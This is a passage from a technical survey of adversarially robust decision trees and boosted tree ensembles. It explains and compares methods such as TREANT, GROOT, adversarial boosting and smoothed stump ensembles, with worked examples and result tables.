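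The same scoring works inside a random forest. For forests of 1,000 trees that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, the average $r^*$ rose from 0.121 to 0.341, and clean accuracy was almost the same (98.6% against 98.3%). The robust trees had a depth of 6 and the ordinary ones a depth of 4, so the robust forest could be larger.

An average radius doesn't determine robust accuracy, because a few inputs with very large radii can raise the average while many others have radii within the attacker's budget. Vos and Verwer rejected the measure because it assumes that every feature is equally easy for an attacker to change.

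To score splits faster in boosted trees, Chen and colleagues checked only four replies by the attacker: moving no points, moving every movable point to the left, moving every movable point to the right, and moving every movable point to the opposite side. Later researchers used this shortcut as the baseline when testing their own methods. It finds the worst case in the six-point example but can miss it elsewhere. Suppose the example also has a class 1 point at 0.47 and the threshold is 0.51. Of the four replies, swapping all three movable points gives the highest impurity, 0.405, but swapping only 0.45 and 0.55 and leaving the new point in place gives 0.476.

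### TREANT and the effect of later splits

Scoring each split perfectly doesn't make the whole tree robust, because the attacker sees the finished tree, and the best attack on the first split may no longer be the best once the tree has grown. *Treant* (2020), by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, introduces a training algorithm of the same name to deal with this problem.

Calzavara and colleagues define their threat model as a list of rules and a budget. Each rule names a feature, the range in which the rule applies, the permitted change and a cost. In their wine data, for example, the attacker may raise an alcohol level below 11% by half a percentage point, at a cost of 20. The attacker can apply rules repeatedly and in any order until the budget runs out. Rules can allow changes in only one direction, which a norm cannot express, and can apply to categorical as well as numerical features.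 Calzavara and colleagues didn't implement the ℓ∞ attacker, which would need a separate budget for each feature.

For a given threshold, TREANT sorts the training points into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those that the attacker can send either way. It then chooses the predictions of the two new leaves, $\hat y_l$ and $\hat y_r$, to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{left}}\ell(\hat y_l,y)+\sum_{\text{right}}\ell(\hat y_r,y)+\sum_{\text{either}}\max\{\ell(\hat y_l,y),\,\ell(\hat y_r,y)\},$$

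where $\ell$ is the loss on one point. Each point in the last group contributes the larger of its two possible losses, so the algorithm never has to list the attacker's combinations. If $\ell$ is convex, the whole sum is convex too, and a standard numerical solver can find the minimum.

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the problem with later splits using seven points labelled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, with squared error as the loss. The attacker can move only the point labelled 0 across the first threshold. An ordinary stump predicts −1 on the left and 2 on the right, for a loss of 2, which rises to 5 when the attacker moves the 0 to the right. TREANT's first split accounts for this move and predicts −1.5 and 1.6, which lowers the worst-case loss to 3.7.

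Now suppose the algorithm splits the right-hand group again, on a feature that the attacker can't change. If it assumes that the 0 will stay on the right, the best new leaves predict 1 (for the 0 and one of the 2s) and 2 (for the others). But the 0 now adds only 1 to the loss on the right, whereas on the left it would add $1.5^2=2.25$. The attacker therefore leaves it on the left, and the worst-case loss becomes 3.75, slightly worse than before the extra split.

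TREANT prevents this by passing a constraint down the tree, which requires the loss on the 0 to be at least 2.25 anywhere in the right-hand subtree. The new leaf therefore has to predict 1.5 instead of 1. The attacker then has no reason to change the move, and the worst-case loss falls to 3. Calzavara and colleagues call this property *attack invariance*. Enforcing it restricts how the tree can grow, and their implementation also forbids any path from testing the same attackable feature twice.

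They built random forests of up to 100 TREANT trees, with at most 8, 32 or 256 leaves per tree, and compared them with ensembles trained using Chen and colleagues' four-reply score. They tried all relevant attacks on every test input, so the accuracies are exact for their attack rules. The table gives results for the largest attack budget they used on each dataset, along with the share of the more common label. No attack can change the prediction of a model that always predicts that label, so its robust accuracy equals this share.

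| Dataset | Rows | More common label | Four-reply score | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (income) | 45,222 | 75% | 74% | 84% |
| Wine (quality) | 6,497 | 63% | 65% | 73% |
| Credit (card default) | 30,000 | 78% | 81% | 81% |
| Malware | 47,580 | 96% | 94% | 95% |

TREANT is clearly better on census and wine, where the four-reply ensembles do only slightly better than a constant prediction, or slightly worse. On credit and malware, the methods perform almost equally. Accuracy is not very informative on malware, because so few of the files are harmless and Calzavara and colleagues gave those files extra weight in training.

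In the wine experiment, some of the TREANT forest's robustness comes from avoiding features the attacker can change. The attacker can lower residual sugar and volatile acidity, and the TREANT forest hardly uses either, while the competing ensembles rely on both. All the ensembles use alcohol level, even though the attacker can change it too, because it predicts quality so well.

TREANT is more conservative than necessary when training a forest. It trains each tree as if the attacker could use the whole budget against that tree alone, but a real attacker has to fool a majority of the trees with a single altered input.

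### GROOT: the worst-case Gini impurity in closed form

GROOT ("Growing Robust Trees"), the algorithm of Vos and Verwer, goes back to scoring one split at a time, but much faster. If $l_0$ and $l_1$ are the numbers of points of each class on the left after the attack, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ those on the right, the weighted Gini impurity of $n$ points is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left(\frac{l_0l_1}{l_0+l_1}+\frac{r_0r_1}{r_0+r_1}\right).$$

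The attacker chooses how many movable points of each class to put on the left. Vos and Verwer proved that the impurity is a concave function of these two numbers, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Setting its derivatives to zero gives a line of maxima, on which $l_0/N_0=l_1/N_1$. This is the equal-shares condition again, now solved with a formula instead of a search. GROOT takes the point on the line closest to the actual counts, because reaching it requires the fewest moves, and rounds it to whole numbers. If that would take more points than the attacker can move, GROOT uses all the movable points available. Rounding and capping can leave the score somewhat below the true worst case.

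GROOT therefore evaluates each threshold in constant time. It also tests more thresholds than Chen and colleagues do. For a point at 3.3 that can move by 0.2, it tries 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5, because the attacker can move the point across a threshold only within this range. Sorting the thresholds, of which there are at most $3n$ per feature, takes most of the time, so the running time grows as $n\log n$, as it does for an ordinary tree. After choosing a split, GROOT passes each point to the side where the attacker would have put it and continues from there. It has no equivalent of TREANT's constraints, so later splits can still allow new attacks.

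The threat model allows a separate range for each feature. A designer can fix a feature, let it change by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, or let it change in one direction only. In the fraud example, a fraudster can wait for an account to get older but can't make it younger. The designer can also specify that attackers can change only malicious inputs.

A parameter $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the points within reach that the attacker moves. Suppose each of the six points stands for a hundred identical ones. When both classes can move, the worst-case impurity at 0.50 is $2\cdot\frac{\rho}{3}\left(1-\frac{\rho}{3}\right)$, which rises from 0 at $\rho=0$ to 0.444 at $\rho=1$. Once $\rho$ passes about 0.44, this impurity exceeds 0.25 and the split at 0.34 scores better. Expected accuracy doesn't become higher at 0.34 until attackers alter half of all inputs, so choosing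 by Gini score is a little too cautious here. If only class 1 can move, the impurity at 0.50 is $\rho/(3+\rho)$, which reaches 0.25 only at $\rho=1$, so GROOT keeps the ordinary split at 0.50 for any smaller value.

Vos and Verwer compared ordinary trees, TREANT, GROOT and the four-reply score on 14 datasets, using trees of depth 4 (at most 16 leaves) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They set $\rho$ to 1 and checked every leaf that a perturbed input could reach, so the robust accuracies below are exact for the test inputs. The last row averages all 14 datasets.

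| Dataset | Rows | Ordinary | Four-reply score | TREANT | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam email) | 4,601 | 34.0% | 84.3% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 34.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Wine | 6,497 | 50.0% | 63.5% | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| Climate simulations | 540 | 74.8% | 84.4% | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Sonar | 208 | 4.9% | 33.6% | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| Haberman (cancer survival) | 306 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 70.6% | 72.2% |
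| Average of 14 | | 55.9% | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.9% |

Robust training raises accuracy under attack by about 20 percentage points on average. On spam and breast cancer, a tree that fits on a page goes from nearly useless under attack to quite good. The choice of robust method matters much less, since the two-point advantage of GROOT and TREANT over the four-reply score is smaller than the variation between test folds on many of the datasets.

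Some of these successes are also no better than always predicting the most common class. Of the 540 climate simulations, 494 have the same outcome, so a constant prediction would have a robust accuracy of 91.5%, exactly TREANT's score. In the sonar data, 111 of the 208 recordings come from metal cylinders, so always predicting metal would have a robust accuracy of 53.4%, higher than that of any of the trees. With a budget of 0.1, sonar may be too hard for trees of this size.

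GROOT trained in seconds and was on average about a hundred times faster than TREANT. But Calzavara and colleagues found TREANT only about three times slower than the four-reply method on wine, and hardly slower on credit. The two teams timed different code under different threat models, and Calzavara and colleagues wrote their own version of the four-reply method, so attack invariance doesn't necessarily make training a hundred times slower. Vos and Verwer say TREANT's running time is exponential in the number of rules, but Calzavara and colleagues show that with one rule per feature, checking whether a point can cross a threshold takes only constant time.

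### Counting worst-case errors directly

Gini impurity is only a stand-in for the number of mistakes, so a split can lower it and add a leaf without making the tree more accurate. In the six-point example, after the split at 0.34, a robust Gini tree would split the right-hand group at 0.675. That separates the points at 0.80 and 0.90 from the two in the middle and lowers the group's worst-case impurity from 0.375 to 0.25. But the middle leaf has one point of each class, so the tree still misclassifies one of them whichever label the leaf gets.

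*Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) introduced FPRDT, which instead minimises the *adversarial 0/1 loss*, the number of training points that the tree gets wrong in the worst case. The threshold at 0.50 has two such errors and the threshold at 0.34 has one. Adding the split at 0.675 does not reduce the loss below one error.

Ordinary tree-growing algorithms don't choose splits by counting errors, because a useful split often leaves the count unchanged. Suppose a node with 90 points of one class and 10 of the other is split into one group of 50 and 0 and another of 40 and 10. The number of errors stays at ten, although one group is now pure and the next split is easier. Guo and colleagues therefore balance the loss at each split against the loss of the whole tree. Their algorithm's running time grows as $n\log n$, like GROOT's.

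### Why greedy robust trees fail on XOR

A greedy algorithm scores each split on its own, so it can miss patterns that only appear when two splits are combined. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR). Points are spread evenly over a square with sides from 0 to 1, and a point has label 1 if exactly one of its coordinates is above 0.5, so the labels form a chessboard of four squares. A tree with three splits classifies every point correctly by splitting the first feature at 0.5 and then splitting each half at 0.5 on the second feature. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ its robust accuracy is 64%, the share of points more than 0.1 away from both dividing lines. But no first split helps by itself, because half the points on each side have label 1 wherever the threshold is.

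Ordinary greedy algorithms often get past this problem by luck. In a random sample, one side of some threshold has slightly more 1s than the other, so the algorithm splits there. If it chooses 0.3 on the first feature, the second feature alone determines every label to the left of that threshold, and the next split on that side separates the labels.

In a sample of 1,000 points, the shares of the two classes to the left of 0.5 typically differ by about three percentage points by chance. An attacker can close that gap by moving 16 points of one class, and about 200 points are within reach. The same is true at nearly every other threshold, so the worst-case gain is zero almost everywhere. TREANT stops when no split reduces the worst-case loss, so it would return a single leaf with a robust accuracy of about 50%. An algorithm that always grows to a fixed depth would have no basis for choosing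 a split.

The remedy is to choose the splits together, by exact optimisation or by a search over whole trees. A better score for individual splits can't solve the problem, because in XOR the first split is useless without the others.

### Training without worst-case splits

The simplest alternative is to add random noise to copies of the training points and grow an ordinary tree on them. This protects against average changes but not the worst one. In the six-point example, with noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, only a quarter of the copies of the point at 0.45 land above 0.50. The expected impurity at 0.50 is 0.153, still below the 0.25 at 0.34, so the tree keeps the vulnerable split. The noise has the same effect as setting GROOT's $\rho$ to 0.25. Calzavara and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows one successful change will use it every time, however unlikely it would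 be as random noise.

In his Delft master's thesis, *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting*, Buijs (2020) changed the splitting criterion but did not model attacks. He looked at the regions of the input space that a tree labels benign, since a malicious user has to get into one of them. He identified three properties that affect robustness: how often the tree uses each feature, how far the malicious leaves are from the benign region, and how many malicious training points the benign region contains. He combined two criteria based on these properties with the ordinary Gini impurity.

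Compared with the best existing method, his best single trees were on average 3.17% more accurate and 5.5% less robust, while his best forests were 2.37% more accurate and 2.87% more robust. These figures aren't comparable with the robust accuracies above, because his attacker has no fixed budget and he measured robustness by the total change (the ℓ1 norm) and by the share of malicious inputs the model misses. But they suggest that part of the benefit of robust training comes from keeping thresholds away from the data, which doesn't require simulating an attacker.

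Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, use a genetic algorithm instead of growing trees greedily. Their program, Meta-Silvae, starts with a population of single-leaf trees. In each round it keeps the best tree unchanged and produces the others by grafting a random branch of one tree onto another. Some of the new trees also gain a split or lose a branch. The program is more likely to choose trees with higher scores as parents. The score is 90% clean accuracy and 10% *stability*, the share of inputs whose prediction no permitted change can alter. An exact verifier computes the stability of each tree.

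Such a search can learn XOR. With these weights and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a single leaf scores about 0.55 and a tree with one split at 0.5 scores about 0.53, so the program is almost as likely to choose the split tree as the leaf for a parent, and a second split then raises the score. However, the small weight on stability makes the search favor clean accuracy. In the six-point example, a threshold of 0.50 would score 0.97 and a threshold of 0.34 would score 0.85, so the search would keep the vulnerable split at 0.50.

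Ranzato and Zanella compared the resulting trees with the robust boosted ensembles of Andriushchenko and Hein, whose accuracies they took from the original paper. Budgets are percentages of each feature's range. Every Meta-Silvae model is a single tree except the one for Fashion-MNIST, which is a forest of 50 trees.

| Dataset | ε | Meta-Silvae: leaves | Clean, robust | Boosted: leaves | Clean, robust |
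|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 33.3% | 4 | 100.0%, 89.1% | 80 | 99.3%, 93.4% |
| Cod-RNA (genetics) | 2.5% | 85 | 95.6%, 88.3% | 913 | 93.1%, 78.7% |
| Diabetes | 5% | 83 | 76.0%, 59.1% | 79 | 72.7%, 64.3% |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 30.2% | 30 | 97.9%, 93.1% | 3,258 | 99.8%, 98.7% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 30.2% | 76 | 98.1%, 88.1% | 3,777 | 99.3%, 96.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 119,986 | 86.4%, 44.8% | 97,279 | 85.8%, 76.8% |

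The breast cancer tree has three splits, so a doctor could memorise it. The ensemble has twenty times as many leaves but classifies only six more of the 137 test inputs correctly under attack. On cod-RNA, the single tree is better than the ensemble on both measures. A tree with 30 leaves is also surprisingly good at telling a 1 from a 5, although it misclassifies 6.9% of inputs under attack, compared with 1.3% for the ensemble.

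Training these single trees took less than half a minute each, but the outcome depends on the random seed. Over 1,000 runs per dataset, most trees had a stability within five percentage points of the median, except on Ionosphere, where half had a stability of at least 65% but as many as a quarter fell below 30%. The verifier measures stability exactly, so one can run the search several times and keep the best tree. Repeating the search doesn't help with Fashion-MNIST, where even 50 trees with about 2,400 leaves each have a robust accuracy 32 percentage points below that of the boosted ensemble.

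## Training boosted trees against the worst case

A robust forest can consist of trees that each resist the attacker separately. Boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the earlier ones, so the damage an attacker can do at a new split depends on the whole ensemble. Suppose an attacker can move an input into a new leaf that adds −1 to its score. The prediction flips if the earlier trees gave the input a score of +0.5, but not if they gave it +5.

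If the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the ensemble's score is $F(x)$, the *margin* of an input is $yF(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Adversarial boosting requires finding the lowest margin an attacker can reach for each training point in each round. Computing this minimum exactly is NP-hard for tree ensembles in general, so training usually relies on an attack, which may overestimate it, or a bound, which may underestimate it.

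### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues used attacks to train boosted trees, in a method they call *adversarial boosting*. Before each new tree is added, an attack makes a copy of every training input, altered to lower the input's margin under the current ensemble. The algorithm then fits the new tree to the originals and the copies together, all with their correct labels.

They tested the method on telling handwritten 2s from 6s. The attack could change up to 28 of the 784 pixels by any amount, too few to make a 2 look like a 6. It repeatedly changes the single pixel that lowers the margin most. To find that pixel quickly, it goes through each tree once and notes which one-pixel change would lead to each leaf, skipping branches that would require changing two pixels. This made it fast enough to attack all 11,876 training images in each of 1,000 rounds, more than 11 million attacks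 in total. The hardened trees needed a depth of 6 instead of 4 to reach an acceptable accuracy, but then classified 99.80% of clean test images correctly, compared with 99.75% for the ordinary boosted trees.

The other models were a random forest (99.80%), a neural network with hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units (99.75%), a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel (99.75%), the two-unit max-out network (99.80%) and two linear classifiers (98.5% each). Kantchelian and colleagues tuned all of them on the test set, so these accuracies are slightly flattering. They measured robustness on 100 test images by the smallest change that flipped each prediction. Among the undefended models, the boosted trees and the forest were the least robust under every norm, and the support vector machine seemed the hardest to evade. Hardening changed the order as follows:

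| Robustness | ℓ0 (pixels changed) | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Hardened boosted trees | Neural network |
| Middle | Neural network | Ordinary boosted trees |
| Lowest | Ordinary boosted trees | Hardened boosted trees |

The hardened trees became harder to evade than the support vector machine under ℓ0, but significantly easier to evade than before under the other three norms. A likely reason is that an attacker who can set a pixel to any value crosses a threshold at 0.01 as easily as one at 0.5. Training against this attacker favors spreading the decision over many pixels, but does not push thresholds away from the data. A tiny change to every pixel can then affect the output more.

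The hardened model's losses in robustness are better established than its gain, because its figures come from the best evasions found rather than a completed exact search. Under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, where it lost robustness, those evasions were already smaller than the exact minimum for the ordinary trees. Under ℓ0, where it gained, a longer search might have found evasions that change fewer pixels.

### Training on every attack at once

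Adversarial boosting uses one altered copy of each input. Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019), in *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, used all of them. A tree only compares features with thresholds, and its training data fix the possible thresholds in advance. Inputs that lie between the same thresholds always reach the same leaves, so one representative is enough for each such group. The attacker's options $A(x)$ then form a finite set, and training minimises

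$$\sum_i \log\sum_{z\in A(x_i)} e^{\,\ell(F(z),\,y_i)},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one input. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth substitute for the maximum. It is never smaller than the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of options. Gradient boosting can minimise it because it only needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the ensemble's score, which exists even though the trees have no useful gradient with respect to the input. Each altered copy gets a weight proportional to $e^{\ell}$. If a person has two possible versions with losses of 0.3 and 1.2, for example, their weights are 0.29 and 0.71. The weights for one person always add up to one, however many attacks are possible.

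Calzavara and colleagues implemented this in LightGBM, another widely used boosting library, and tested it on census data, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. People who don't can lie to qualify for a loan, for instance by adding up to eight working hours a week or $2,500 in capital gains. The attack rules allow at most 432 versions of one person. The table shows results under the strongest attack. *Precision* is the share of predicted high earners who are high earners, *recall* is the share of high earners the model finds, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two. Recall doesn't change under attack, since high earners have no reason to lie. The accuracies are calculated from precision and recall, assuming that a quarter of the test set are high earners.

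| Training | Precision: clean, attacked | Recall | F1: clean, attacked | Accuracy: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.763, 0.625 | 0.635 | 0.693, 0.630 | 86%, 81% |
| Adversarial boosting | 0.842, 0.822 | 0.505 | 0.631, 0.626 | 85%, 85% |
| All attacks at once | 0.764, 0.653 | 0.663 | 0.710, 0.658 | 86%, 83% |

Training on all attacks gives the best F1 both with and without an attack, while adversarial boosting gives the best accuracy under attack. Calzavara and colleagues attribute adversarial boosting's low recall to the altered copies in its training data, which all belong to low earners and so teach the model to predict low income too often. A lender mainly worried about low earners passing as high earners might still prefer adversarial boosting, although it rejects half of the people who should qualify.

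The method has to list every attack. This is feasible with 432 versions of a person, but not for ℓ∞ attacks on images. Even if each of 784 pixels could fall on either side of just one threshold, each image would have $2^{784}$ versions.

### An exact worst case for stumps

Andriushchenko and Hein avoid the list by using the shape of the ℓ∞ box, in which the attacker can move each feature without using up any budget for the others. A stump depends on only one feature. If $S_k$ is the set of stumps $f_t$ that split feature $k$, the worst-case margin of the ensemble is a sum of separate problems:

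$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} yF(x+\delta)=\sum_{k}\;\min_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{t\in S_k} y f_t(x_k+\delta_k).$$

For each feature, the inner sum is a step function of a single number. The algorithm sorts the thresholds that the perturbation can reach, goes through them in order while updating the sum, and keeps the lowest sum. Sorting takes the most time, so an ensemble of $T$ stumps takes $O(T\log T)$ time per input. For an ensemble of 16 stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein checked all 271,617 test inputs of cod-RNA, a genetics dataset, in 69 milliseconds, while the MILP took 6.5 minutes.

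Training uses the same separation. Because the loss $L$ falls as the margin rises, the worst-case loss is simply the loss at the lowest margin. When the algorithm tries a new stump on feature $j$, the minima for all other features stay as they are. On feature $j$, the new threshold cuts the interval within the attacker's reach in two. Let $h_l$ and $h_r$ be the lowest totals of the existing stumps on the left and right parts. If the new stump adds $u$ on the left and $v$ on the right, the new worst case on this feature is

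$$\min\{\,h_l+yu,\;\;h_r+yv\,\}.$$

For example, take an input at 0.5 with true class +1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The ensemble's one stump gives +2 from 0.45 upwards and −1 below. The algorithm tries a second stump that gives +2 below 0.55 and −1 from there on. To the left of 0.55, the attacker can move the input below 0.45, where the first stump gives −1, so $h_l=-1$. To the right, the first stump always gives +2, so $h_r=2$. The worst case is $\min\{-1+2,\;2-1\}=1$, which is positive, so the input is robust.

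A minimum of linear functions is concave, so the loss is convex in $u$ and $v$, and a simple numerical search finds the best pair for any given threshold. The algorithm repeats this for each candidate threshold and feature and keeps the stump with the lowest worst-case loss over the training set. Each update is therefore optimal, but the finished ensemble may not be, because boosting doesn't revise earlier stumps.

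### A bound for deeper trees

With deeper trees, the problem no longer separates by feature, because one leaf can depend on several features. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore separate it by tree instead:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} yF(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\tilde G(x,y)=\sum_{t}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y f_t(x+\delta).$$

This is the easily computed bound described earlier, the sum of the worst reachable leaves, and training is designed to raise it. The algorithm stores one number, $\tilde G$, for each training point. It grows each new tree to minimise the loss evaluated at the sum of $\tilde G$ and the new tree's worst reachable leaf, then updates $\tilde G$.

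For the two stumps in the example, the bound is −2 although the true minimum is +1, because no single input reaches both −1 leaves. Training with the exponential loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$ therefore counts this point $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as much as it should. The error can also grow with the ensemble. Fifty copies of the pair would have a bound of −100 and a true minimum of +50.

Later splits can undo part of the gain of earlier ones. TREANT solves this problem with constraints, while Andriushchenko and Hein solve it by pruning. After growing a tree, they remove splits from the bottom up, judging each by its effect on the bounded loss of the whole ensemble. Even if only the root split remains, it is certain to lower the bounded loss, so every new tree improves the guarantee on the training data. In the worst case, the time to fit a tree grows as $n^2$ in the number of training points,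 compared with $n\log n$ for XGBoost.

Restricting the ensemble can also prevent this looseness. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, require thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The attacker can then use each feature against at most one tree, so the worst leaves of different trees never conflict and the per-tree sum is exact under the ℓ∞ norm. Under ℓ1 or ℓ2, the attacker must still divide one budget among the trees, and computing the exact worst case remains NP-hard. The two stumps in the example break the rule because their thresholds are only 0.1 apart.

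Calzavara and colleagues built the restriction into LightGBM and report that the resulting models are accurate enough for practical use and can be verified up to two orders of magnitude faster than ordinary ensembles. The restriction becomes severe when $\varepsilon$ is large. If features run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, at most two trees can split on the same feature, so a dataset with ten features allows no more than 20 trees.

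### Eight binary tasks

Andriushchenko and Hein compared four ways of training boosted trees of depth 4 on eight two-class tasks. The first three datasets are tabular and the rest are pairs of image classes. To train on attacks, they followed adversarial boosting but used an ℓ∞ attack. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, which they computed exactly with the MILP.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary | Trained on attacks | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein |
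|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3%, 19.0% | 100.0%, 73.0% | 99.3%, 86.9% | 99.3%, 93.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3%, 44.8% | 73.4%, 53.2% | 77.9%, 59.7% | 72.7%, 64.3% |
| Cod-RNA | 0.025 | 96.6%, 58.4% | 89.1%, 75.2% | 89.8%, 75.8% | 93.1%, 78.7% |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 99.9%, 9.3% | 98.7%, 91.0% | 99.7%, 97.1% | 99.8%, 98.7% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 99.6%, 10.4% | 97.7%, 84.9% | 99.5%, 93.1% | 99.3%, 96.2% |
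| Sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 98.3%, 0.2% | 94.5%, 85.9% | 96.9%, 86.8% | 96.4%, 92.0% |
| Road signs, 100 or roadworks | 0.031 | 99.1%, 94.0% | 99.0%, 91.6% | 98.5%, 90.3% | 97.4%, 95.3% |
| Road signs, 30 or 70 | 0.031 | 85.8%, 68.6% | 83.8%, 73.3% | 88.5%, 71.2% | 86.2%, 79.1% |

(For ordinary trees on cod-RNA, the paper's main comparison gives 62.4%, but its breakdown by depth identifies this as the accuracy under an attack and gives 58.4% as the exact figure.)

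Training on the bound gives the highest robust accuracy on all eight tasks. Clean accuracy doesn't fall on breast cancer, but it falls by nearly five percentage points on diabetes. About 65% of the people in the diabetes dataset don't have diabetes, so always predicting "no diabetes" would be about as robust as the best of these tree ensembles. On the first road-sign task, the other two defences make the model easier to fool than ordinary training does. Andriushchenko and Hein point out that their own models for this task use only a few pixels, and that shifting the image by several pixels would make them fail.

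They also trained stumps with the exact method, choosing the number by robust accuracy on validation data:

| Dataset | Stumps | Clean, robust | Trees of depth 4 | Robust accuracy of the trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2 | 94.9%, 89.1% | 46 | 93.4% |
| Diabetes | 1 | 72.7%, 68.2% | 9 | 64.3% |
| Cod-RNA | 16 | 88.8%, 77.4% | 36 | 78.7% |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 274 | 99.3%, 96.4% | 126 | 98.7% |
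| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 83 | 97.0%, 90.8% | 88 | 96.2% |
| Sandals or sneakers | 174 | 94.3%, 89.2% | 128 | 92.0% |
| Road signs, 100 or roadworks | 109 | 98.0%, 93.3% | 105 | 95.3% |
| Road signs, 30 or 70 | 227 | 87.1%, 72.4% | 148 | 79.1% |

Very small models do well on the two medical datasets. Two stumps resist 89.1% of attacks on the breast cancer data, and a single stump is more robust on diabetes than nine trees. Three stumps trained with the method of Chen and colleagues do better still on diabetes, with 76.6% clean and 69.5% robust accuracy. The diabetes test set has only 154 inputs, so differences of a few points could be chance, but these results don't suggest that the task requires a large ensemble. The image tasks need dozens or hundreds of stumps, and trees still do better than stumps on them.

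Trees of depth 4 were more robust than trees of depth 2 on every task, but increasing the depth to 8 helped only on some. It raised robust accuracy on the digits 2 and 6 from 96.2% to 97.0% but lowered it on the first road-sign task from 95.3% to 89.4%.

### Why training on found attacks lost

In these experiments, the bound was almost exact on the models trained with it, although in theory a loose bound could be a poor training target. On the digits 2 and 6, the bound certifies none of the test images for the ordinary trees, even though 10.4% are robust. For the trees trained on the bound, it certifies 95.9% of the images, and 96.2% are robust. Computing the bound for the whole test set takes 0.1 seconds, compared with 2.6 minutes for the MILP.

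The position of the thresholds helps explain this. More than 80% of the pixels in MNIST images are either 0 or 1. The ordinary model puts most of its thresholds very close to these two values, where an attacker can cross nearly all of them. The bound-trained model puts almost all of its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where an attacker cannot move most pixels across them when $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. If the attacker can cross few thresholds, the worst leaves of different trees have few chances to conflict. Stumps allow a direct test because one can train them on either the bound or the exact worst case. The two versions had similar robust accuracies, with neither consistently ahead, and training on the bound was about four times faster.

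Training on attacks protects only against the changes that the attack finds. Andriushchenko and Hein used an attack that picks features at random, moves each to one end of its permitted range, and keeps the change if the margin falls. It made ten attempts per input and returned one altered copy. With ten features, the permitted changes form a box with 1,024 corners, and a tree can label one corner correctly and the next incorrectly. On breast cancer, the model trained this way was 80.3% accurate under a 20-step version of the same attack, but its exact robust accuracy was 73.0%. The bound-trained model scored 93.4% on both.

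Boosting also can't move a badly placed threshold in an earlier tree, so later trees can only outweigh it. A network, by contrast, adjusts all its weights in response to new attacks at every training step. When Andriushchenko and Hein chose the number of trees on validation data, training on attacks stopped after three trees on breast cancer and one on diabetes, compared with 46 and nine for training on the bound. They suggest that either boosted trees need a better way to train on attacks, or the approach doesn't suit models built in stages.

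For networks at that time, by contrast, adversarial training usually gave higher accuracy under attack than training on a provable bound, and much higher clean accuracy. The bounds for networks were loose, and making them small constrained the networks so much that boosted trees could compete with certified convolutional networks even on images. The advantage of training on a bound therefore depends on how tight it is, and for trees the bound is tight and takes little computation.

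The weak point of this argument is the attack used in training. Ten random attempts are few, and on the ordinary model for the digits 1 and 5, even the 20-step version made accuracy appear to be 40.9% when it was really 9.3%. Andriushchenko and Hein did not train with an attack as strong as the leaf-by-leaf search that Zhang and colleagues published the following year. Doing so might have narrowed the gap.

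### Smoothed stump ensembles

Randomised smoothing of a network has to estimate $p$, the probability of the winning class under noise, by sampling. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) calculates $p$ exactly for stumps and obtains guarantees for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

The algorithm first adds up all the stumps that split the same feature, which gives one step function per feature. The noise in each feature is independent, so the ensemble's score is a sum of independent random numbers. The probability of each step is the chance that the noisy feature lands between two neighbouring thresholds. Suppose one feature contributes 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, and another contributes 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. Their total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.06, 0.38 and 0.56. The algorithm builds the distribution of the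 full score in this way, adding one feature at a time. It rounds the leaf values to a grid of about 100 levels so that the number of possible totals grows slowly instead of doubling with each feature.

The calculation took 1.2 seconds for about 2,000 images of 2s and 6s with an ensemble of more than 500 stumps. It also removes the limit that sampling puts on the radius, because $p$ can be as close to 1 as the ensemble allows. The average certified radius on the digits 1 and 5 was 33% larger than with 100,000 samples per image.

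Horváth and colleagues train the stumps for the same noise. In the simpler version, each training point counts partly on both sides of a threshold, in proportion to the probability that its noisy copy lands there, and the algorithm trains one stump for each feature. The boosted versions are trained to certify inputs at a chosen radius. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.7, for example, certifying an input requires the model to classify at least 76% of its noisy copies correctly. For an input of class 1, the 24th percentile of the scores on those copies must therefore exceed 0.5. One boosted version fits each new stump to the difference between the label and this percentile. The other gives more weight to training points it can't yet certify and trains another group of stumps on them.

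The table compares the boosted stumps with Wang and colleagues' (2020) earlier certified method for stumps. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

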